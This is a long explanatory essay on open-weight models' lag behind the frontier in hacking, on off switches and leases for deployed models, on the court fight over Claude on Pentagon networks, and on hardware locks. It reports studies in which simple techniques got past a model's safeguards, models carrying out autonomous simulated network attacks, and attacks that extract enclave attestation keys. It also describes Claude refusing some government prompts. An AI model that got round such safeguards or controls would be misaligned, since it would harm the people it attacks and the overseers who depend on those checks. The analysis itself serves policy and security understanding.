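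*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on these tasks. The second places a model in a simulated network, where it must carry out a whole attack on its own. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

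The longer lag on full attacks suggests that open models are weaker at sustaining a plan, though AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled for that reason or because one step was too hard. AISI considered its simulated-network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models appear to be catching up faster in this field. AISI also thought its setup slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one.

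CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a similar figure for the same model on hacking, placing it level with Opus 4.6, about four months behind. Overall, the model was level only with GPT-5.2, about six months behind. Epoch AI found a longer lag on hacking for the next version. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a hacking index, compared with the four-month general average from earlier in the year.

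| Measure | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general, October 2025 | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general, May 2026 | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
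| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release | 64 days |

The average can be misleading for a single model, as it is for Kimi K3. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also asked it to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference.

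So hacking ability isn't consistently ahead of or behind the general average. None of these measures covers help with biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. This gap matters because one good answer in those fields may be enough to do harm.

### How long a switch protects

Catch-up time gives a rough limit on what a shutdown can achieve against one ability:

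time protected = catch-up time − age of the hosted model when the provider withdraws it

If other models take four months to catch up, withdrawing a model in its first week keeps the ability from most people for nearly four months, but withdrawing it after four months achieves almost nothing. By then s in the formula for harm averted, the share of stopped harm that resumes with another model, is close to 1. Providers will probably discover some dangers only after months of use, when withdrawal has lost most of its value.

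Claude Mythos Preview, for example, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed The Last Ones in three of ten tries in AISI's tests. On 27 July, 111 days after that announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had completed it in one of ten. The simulation has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so Kimi K3's result shows only that it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself.

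GLM-5.3 was a more serious substitute. Z.ai published its weights around 28 August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They published the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking.

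It is less clear that GLM-5.3 had fully caught up. Six or seven months before the release of its weights was about February, before Mythos Preview. Six or seven months before Barry's publication in October was about the time of the Mythos announcement. This may not matter much for defenders, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack at hand, and a downloadable model can reach that point well before it equals the hosted one.

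The attacker also has to run the model. A 2025 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with today's leading models within a year. Until then, most individuals who want that level of capability need to rent hardware or use a company that hosts the open model, and that company can cut them off.

Price is unlikely to deter attackers in the meantime. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against roughly $85 with the comparable versions of Claude.

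### Marginal risk and the use of delay

The case for open release often starts from marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by this standard. They asked researchers to name the threat, describe existing defences and show how much risk the open model adds. Most studies of misuse at the time had not done this, so claims of a large added risk lacked good evidence.

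By this reasoning, publishing a model is less dangerous when an equivalent one can already be downloaded, just as an off switch is less useful in that case. The argument has a weakness when companies apply it one release at a time. Once GLM-5.3 is part of the baseline, the next open model may add only slightly to the risk, and so may the one after that. Each release can look harmless even though the whole series adds a great deal of risk. A fairer test would compare the new model with a world in which nobody had yet published the dangerous ability, but a single company can't restore that world by withholding its own model.

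Other researchers accept that dangerous abilities will spread and want to make better use of the time before they do. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that restricting AI becomes harder as it gets cheaper to build, so societies should also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability similarly, as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

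Project Glasswing put this into practice, and defenders found thousands of serious flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. But they also have to fix the flaws and get the fixes to users, and publishing a fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but had not yet sent to users. The model used them to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The delay before GLM-5.3 arrived would have helped Firefox's users more if updates had reached them sooner.

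By October 2026 some supporters of open models were having doubts. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) followed a run of critical security disclosures that people had started calling "Black October". Lambert took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. A surge in disclosures also doesn't show whether open models caused it, since defenders using closed models find flaws too.

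An advantage of open models over hosted ones is that nobody can cut off users who run their own copies. AISI, which is concerned about the risks, notes that a provider can't change or withdraw an open model that a user's work depends on.

Security teams may need that independence at short notice. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, called that overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points can be true. Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff, so its success with an open model is a poor guide to how a hospital would manage.

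Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the delay to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. This approach resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and it lets a developer change its plans before the weights are out. But Glasswing's partners had nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out and still left many flaws unpatched, so two weeks can't have achieved much beyond testing the model.

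### Safeguards that survive modification

Another way to limit the harm is to build open models that remain fairly safe after somebody has altered them. Filters and monitoring can't ensure this, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. Casper and colleagues concede that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. The practical aim is to make removing the safeguards so laborious that fewer people manage it.

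Developers try to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse a question may leave the answer in the model, and removing knowledge from a finished model has proved difficult. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which filtering the data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. In one, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

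Data filtering has had uneven results, and it was ineffective in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. It seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. But removing most of a field such as virology, which makes a model safer to publish, also makes it less useful to honest users such as medical researchers. Researchers also can't yet predict which abilities a model will develop by combining facts that each look harmless.

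Others are developing training methods that make unwanted abilities harder to restore, and ways to test those methods. Casper and colleagues want developers to test altered versions of a model before publishing it. Ordinary safety tests can miss the dangers of altered models. CAISI, for instance, tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Developers have to find an open model's weaknesses before release because they can't fix them afterwards, as they could in a hosted model.

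A durable safeguard lowers s by making downloaded copies a worse substitute for a hosted model that someone has switched off. It doesn't let the developer switch off the downloaded copies, so k (the share of harmful use on copies the provider can stop) remains zero for them. Such a safeguard looks at least partly feasible for biological weapons. Casper and colleagues regard its feasibility for hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge. A version of GLM-5.2 without knowledge of how to break into computers would have been safer to publish, but probably less useful to Hugging Face.

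## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

A developer can lose the ability to switch off a model even if it never publishes the weights. Anthropic gave up control of running copies of Claude when it supplied the model to the US military. The military later excluded the company, partly because it feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation. Two courts examined that fear in 2026 and reached opposite results.

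### A copy Anthropic could not reach

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. Most of the facts about the arrangement were undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

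Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to behave well, running safeguards that monitor for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had much weaker monitoring. A program gave prompts a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

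Anthropic's role in installing Claude ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read the prompts. It could not send a software update either, because changing Claude means training a new model and replacing the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it for use, and Anthropic only responded to their feedback.

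In the formula for harm averted, k (the share of harmful use on copies the provider can stop) was therefore zero for Claude Gov. A remote switch alone would not have helped much, because d (the chance that the provider notices and acts) would also have been close to zero. The Pentagon could still stop the model, and presumably so could the cloud companies that hosted it.

### The refused uses

By January 2026 the military's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

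In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

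On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

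Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

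### The fear of a hidden switch

Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He feared back doors and hidden biases, and thought the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Two episodes seem to have made Michael suspicious. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question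 raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

The commander's call to Anthropic would have been a contractual duty. Michael understandably disliked the alarming idea of a commander waiting for a company to answer the phone, but if the commander had skipped the call, Anthropic could not have stopped the model and might never have found out. The only obstacle would have been Claude itself, if its training led it to refuse.

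Anthropic responded to the memorandum by saying it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The government offered the California court no evidence to the contrary, backed away from the claim about back doors, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designations under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin ruled for the company. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

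| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Lack of access to the running model | Removed the main basis for the claimed risk | Did not remove the risk, because Anthropic trains each new version |
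| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted because of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that a supplier could "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny reports that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

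In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This case is less worrying than it sounds. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

The majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had hinted at this in May. In an exchange with Anthropic's lawyer, he said it didn't really matter whether the judges considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because AI would be "totally different" by then (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

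Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". These suggest deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon which uses it would not permit. She warned that the company's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) made the related complaint that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

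The different definitions explain much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas relied on the timeline, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when the negotiations collapsed. Lin gave more weight to the insults in the officials' announcements, Michael's friendly email and the government's later interest in using Mythos, all of which looked odd if officials expected sabotage.

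Both judges have a point. The timeline suggests that the contract set off the dispute, but the email makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would not have changed what Anthropic could technically do to Claude. Officials could reply that it would have changed what Anthropic was likely to do, but a company intending sabotage would presumably have signed anyway.

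On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion remains in force.

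### Stopping this version or shaping the next

The majority was right that a supplier without a kill switch still has power over its customer. The supplier can stop selling new versions or train the next one to refuse more. A customer that keeps the old version gradually falls behind, as a thief with stolen weights does.

But this power works much more slowly than a switch. A switch could stop the model in the middle of a battle, which Michael said he feared. With a new version, the customer tests it first and then chooses whether to install it, and the old version can keep running in the meantime. If the new version refuses to plan an air strike, the Pentagon can reject it and look for another supplier without interrupting an operation.

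Testing can't remove the risk completely. It would probably reveal a model that refused ordinary military work, but it could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A supplier could in principle plant such a behaviour in advance, and it would need no outside connection, so Anthropic's lack of access to the running model does not rule this out.

But every company that trains models for the Pentagon has the same opportunity, as the government more or less conceded. Replacing Anthropic therefore reduces the danger only if the new supplier is less inclined to use that opportunity. The majority could argue that Anthropic showed its inclination by refusing the two uses. But because Anthropic objected openly, the Pentagon knew which behaviours to test for. A supplier that signed the clause and kept its objections to itself would be harder to check.

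Planned removal is also easier on the customer than a sudden stop. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude, so it had time to find substitutes. Removal was a reasonable way to avoid depending on a supplier it distrusted, but it could have just stopped buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer argued, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority replied that checking every contractor's possible uses of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain, and that Hegseth could choose "a clean break".

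### A switch in someone else's hands

A real remote switch would have given the Pentagon better reason to worry than anything in Michael's memorandum. A supplier might use it during a contract dispute, or because it misunderstood an operation it could only partly see. An enemy who broke into the supplier's systems might also use it. Frankel had a similar worry about a stolen destruct code. A foreign customer also faces the risk that the supplier's government will order a shutdown, as Washington did in June 2026.

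It would also be hard for Anthropic to use the switch well unless the Pentagon shared secrets with it. To tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, Anthropic would need to see prompts about military operations, and a copy of those prompts on its own systems would be a target for spies. If the Pentagon withheld the prompts, the company would have to act on rumours and press reports.

Leaving the off switch with the Pentagon works fairly well when the model is faulty. Commanders don't want a model that misidentifies targets any more than Anthropic does, and they can stop using it at once. But they may be slower than Anthropic to notice the fault. If Anthropic discovered a serious flaw in Claude Gov, it could only warn the Pentagon and hope that officials acted. After the events of February, officials might suspect the warning was another attempt to influence how they used the model.

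It works much worse when the harm comes from what the user intends. If officials used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, they would have no reason to stop it, and the people under surveillance probably wouldn't know. Anthropic could sue over a breach of contract, but it would first have to learn of the breach, perhaps from a leak.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for leaving such decisions to the government. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, thought Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic is unelected, and Congress and the courts exist to supervise the military. This is a strong argument against letting a company veto individual operations. It is weaker for surveillance, because Amodei's complaint was that the law had not caught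 up, so a promise to obey it might permit much of what he feared.

Anthropic couldn't rely on its contract as a substitute for that supervision, because it couldn't see whether the Pentagon complied. The contract's prohibitions may still have had some effect, since officials and contractors often follow terms that nobody can enforce technically. The Pentagon was determined to remove them, which suggests that it expected them to matter, though it may also have been defending a principle.

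Trained refusals are the only control that stays with a model after the supplier loses access. They would work on a disconnected machine, without Anthropic reading anyone's prompts. But the D.C. Circuit majority counted built-in restrictions as part of the security risk, even when the supplier is open about them. Unless the full court changes that ruling, companies that want to sell to the Pentagon have a reason to leave such refusals out.

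## Locks for models on other people's machines

Anthropic had no way to stop Claude Gov once the Pentagon was running it. Companies now sell systems that let a developer install a model on a customer's machine without letting the customer read the weights. At least one of these systems also stops the model if the machine loses contact with the developer, which makes it the closest thing in AI to a PAL, the code lock on a nuclear weapon.

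### From encrypted file to running model

A machine has to decrypt the weights before running the model, and on an ordinary computer an administrator can then read them in memory. A protected processor prevents this by setting aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that even the operating system cannot read. Nvidia has built a similar protected mode into its recent AI chips.

The developer also needs to know that a distant machine really has an enclave and is running approved software in it. Attestation provides the proof. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

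1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the customer and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The customer's machine starts a loader program in an enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key of its own.
3. The loader sends this signed report to the key server, along with a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the loader can read.
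4. The server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary key and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the weights inside the enclave, and the model can start answering prompts.

Someone who copies the encrypted file to an unapproved machine can't use it, because that machine can't produce the right report. The procedure also gives the customer some protection. The loader contains no secrets, so the customer can read its source code, build the program independently and compare the result with the installed version. The Pentagon could have used this kind of check to rule out a hidden off switch in the loader, but not hidden behaviour in the model.

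The key server needs protection too. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. For models that need either of RAND's top two security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend generating the key inside the enclave and never letting it out. That makes sense in a developer's own data centre, but on a customer's machine it would leave the developer with no key to withhold.

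These steps control only whether the model starts. Once the decrypted weights are in the enclave, the model can keep running until its next restart, even if the developer refuses to release the key again. To stop a running model, the developer needs a lease, which is a rule in the loader that shuts the model down unless a new approval arrives in time.

### Locks on sale in 2026

Google offers a version of Gemini that runs on a server on the customer's premises. The customer buys a specified Dell machine with eight Nvidia chips, and a technician visits to install the software. The machine has to stay online so that Google can keep verifying it. If the connection drops for more than 30 minutes, the enclaves shut down until it returns, so the arrangement is in effect a 30-minute lease. Google describes the verification as a security check and does not mention using it against customers, but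 Google could presumably stop the model by declining to approve the machine.

According to Google, the service has been in public preview since September 2025. Its documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far from the company's best model. The same platform is much less strict with customers' ordinary programs, which keep running for up to seven days without a connection, according to Google's *Survivability mode*.

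In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale announced a version of Gemini that runs without a network connection. *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026) presents it as a product for defence contractors, hospitals and financial institutions, among others. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the weights exist only in memory that empties when the power goes off. He said that if somebody tampers with the machine, it turns itself off and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back.

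Driggers did not mention a lease. Google can withhold the next version, which arrives over a private connection or on a replacement server, but apparently can't stop the current one. Driggers also didn't explain how a disconnected machine gets the model back after a power cut. If the machine needs a new key from Google each time, Google could refuse to supply one at any restart.

Other developers can buy the parts of such a lock. Nvidia publishes a design in which a key server releases the key to the weights only after attestation. Fortanix, which sells key-management software for this purpose, promises to revoke the key and end the session if the machine deviates at all from its approved state. This stops an altered machine from running the model, but does not by itself stop the owner of an unaltered machine from misusing it. Fortanix names the voice company ElevenLabs as a user, and in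 May 2026 Nvidia announced that SpaceXAI's models would also be available on customers' own machines with this kind of protection.

| System | What happens without a connection |
|---|---|
| Gemini on Google's connected server | Stops after 30 minutes |
| Customers' other software on the same platform | Runs for up to seven days |
| Gemini on Cirrascale's disconnected server | Keeps running |
| Nvidia and Fortanix components | Depends on the rules the developer sets |

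A lock with a lease lets the provider stop more copies, but it does little to raise d, the chance that the provider notices and acts, in the formula for harm averted. Customers buy these systems largely to keep their data private, and in Nvidia's design the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. A customer could continuously collect answers for distillation without the developer noticing. The developer could put automatic misuse checks in the enclave that report only serious violations, but the customer would probably find them when inspecting the loader and would have to agree to them.

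### Choosing the length of a lease

Suppose a model runs on a machine with no network link, under a seven-day lease. Once a week somebody brings a renewal code signed by the developer, and the loader lets the model run for another seven days. To stop the model, the developer withholds the next code. The model then runs until its current lease expires, which can take up to a week. If the developer is equally likely to decide at any time, the average wait is three and a half days.

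A shorter lease stops the model sooner but creates more chances for accidents. The last column of this table is based on an invented rate of one late code in a hundred.

| Lease | Longest wait | Average wait | Accidental stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 3.7 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 0.5 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.1 |

The customer can reduce accidental shutdowns by renewing early. If a courier comes every five days with a code that lasts seven, a delivery can be up to two days late without interrupting work. But the model then has between two and seven days left when the developer decides to stop it, so the average wait rises to four and a half days.

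Whether a delay of a few days matters depends on how quickly the harm is done. The data thieves linked to ShinyHunters attacked for about three weeks. If the harm in such a campaign were spread evenly and the provider decided to act on the first day, a delay of three and a half days would let about a sixth of it happen. But some of the break-ins Anthropic has described took two or three hours, so even a one-day lease would usually expire too late to interrupt them.

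Some customers might want a long lease. If the loader accepts no other stop signal, a new 90-day lease guarantees that the developer can't switch the model off for 90 days. A ship's crew could renew before leaving port and know how long the model would keep running. This would ease much of the Pentagon's fear of a shutdown during an operation, and the developer could still end the arrangement within three months.

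A lease on a disconnected machine also needs a clock that the customer can't set back, because the loader can't check the time against anything outside the machine. Connected systems like Google's avoid this problem because the server can keep the time.

### Locks in the chip

A lock in the chip could stop any model that runs on that chip, including copies that a lock on the weights can't stop, such as downloaded open models and stolen weights that somebody has already decrypted.

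Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described a simple version called offline licensing. The chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator, which the owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet. Petrie thought manufacturers could add this to some existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. The chips would need three fairly common features: a check that only allows the manufacturer's own firmware, a block on returning to older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power and can record which licences have been used.

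An owner who doesn't want the lock might not install the update, so the lock would work best on new chips. Petrie designed it mainly to prevent unregulated training of the most powerful models, which takes a very large number of chips. Running a stolen model takes far fewer, and a thief could use chips sold before anyone required licences.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on what the chip does. If anybody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret keys inside, including the one the chip uses to sign its reports. It could also permanently ruin the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses, much as some nuclear weapons disable themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible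 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the hardware into new chips, retrofitting it to existing ones, or using firmware alone.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described FlexHEGs as still "conceptual" in June 2025 and recommended developing offline licensing in parallel because it could be ready sooner. No leading AI chip appears to have come with either kind of lock by late 2026.

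*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering a model so that it works properly only on approved hardware. A model with a "soft" lock runs more slowly or less well on other hardware. For example, a developer can store the weights in a four-bit number format that only two widely available kinds of hardware supported at the time. A model with a "hard" lock doesn't work on other hardware at all, for instance because it depends on quirks of the approved chip.

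Neither lock is an off switch, because an approved machine can keep running the model forever. The locks are more useful against a thief who has the weights but the wrong chips. A soft lock based on a number format weakens as more manufacturers support that format.

### Attacks on protected processors

In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in current Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys the processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one. The team showed that the attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's protected AI chips. Earlier that autumn, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had bypassed Intel's and AMD's protections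 on machines with an older type of memory, using a device that cost about $50.

Intel and AMD answered that their enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable when a cloud company guards the machines, but it is much less reassuring for a lock on a customer's premises, where the customer has constant access to the machine and may be the person the developer wants to keep out. Google uses Intel's attestation technology for its connected Gemini service, though the machine may have other defences that would stop such an attack. Cirrascale's self-disabling server and the sealed flexHEG enclosure are meant to make physical attacks harder, but outsiders have little evidence of how well they work.

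An intruder may not need physical access. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that an enclave does not protect against flaws in the approved software. A bug in the loader could leak the weights even if the machine had passed every check. Attackers might also tamper with the tools the developer uses to build the loader, or find a badly protected backup of the weights.

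A single success defeats the lock everywhere, because a copy extracted from one machine needs neither a key nor a lease. The risk therefore grows with the number of customers. If each of n machines has a chance p of losing its weights in a given year, and the machines are independent, then

chance of at least one extraction = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, an invented figure, the chance of losing the weights that year is 1% for a developer with one such customer and 63% for a developer with 100. Choosing customers carefully may therefore matter as much as the hardware. Most hospitals and banks have no reason to break into a machine they rent, but a hostile state could bribe an employee at one of them or order a server through a front company.

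When researchers publish an attack, a developer can stop releasing keys to vulnerable machines and protect its next model. The lock still offers some protection against a thief with modest skills and makes it harder for a customer to claim that a leak was an accident.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia has opposed locks that would let someone disable its chips. In August 2025, soon after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company pointed out that its chips are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia called such hardware controls "permanent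 flaws" and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Nvidia was objecting to controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. Its own design for on-premises models is slightly at odds with that objection, because it lets a developer withhold the key to a model. But a customer who rents a locked model has agreed to the lock, and the chip can still run something else if the developer refuses a renewal.

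*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI chips should need periodic authorisation to keep working. Its claims for such features are more modest than Nvidia's critique might suggest. They are meant to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security. The paper also notes that companies already rely on enclaves to protect their own data, so the technology should improve anyway. Petrie argues that manufacturers have a commercial reason to cooperate, because governments might let them sell locked chips to customers who can't currently buy any.

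Offline licensing also partly addresses the worry about hackers, because the chip doesn't accept remote shutdown commands. An attacker would have to target the regulator instead. An attacker who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anyone, which would defeat the lock but leave honest users' chips running. Disabling the licensing office would stop every chip whose licence expired before the office recovered. Longer licences would give the office more time to recover, but would also make the off switch slower.

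Nvidia's objection is therefore sound against a single signal that could disable millions of chips at once, but weaker against a lock that uses long licences and covers only data-centre chips. Most of Nvidia's examples also come from outside the AI data centres that these proposals concern. Even so, if somebody found a flaw in a lock built into the silicon, the manufacturer might be unable to repair chips it had already sold.

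### The Chip Security Act

Congress has so far focused on finding smuggled chips rather than disabling them. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

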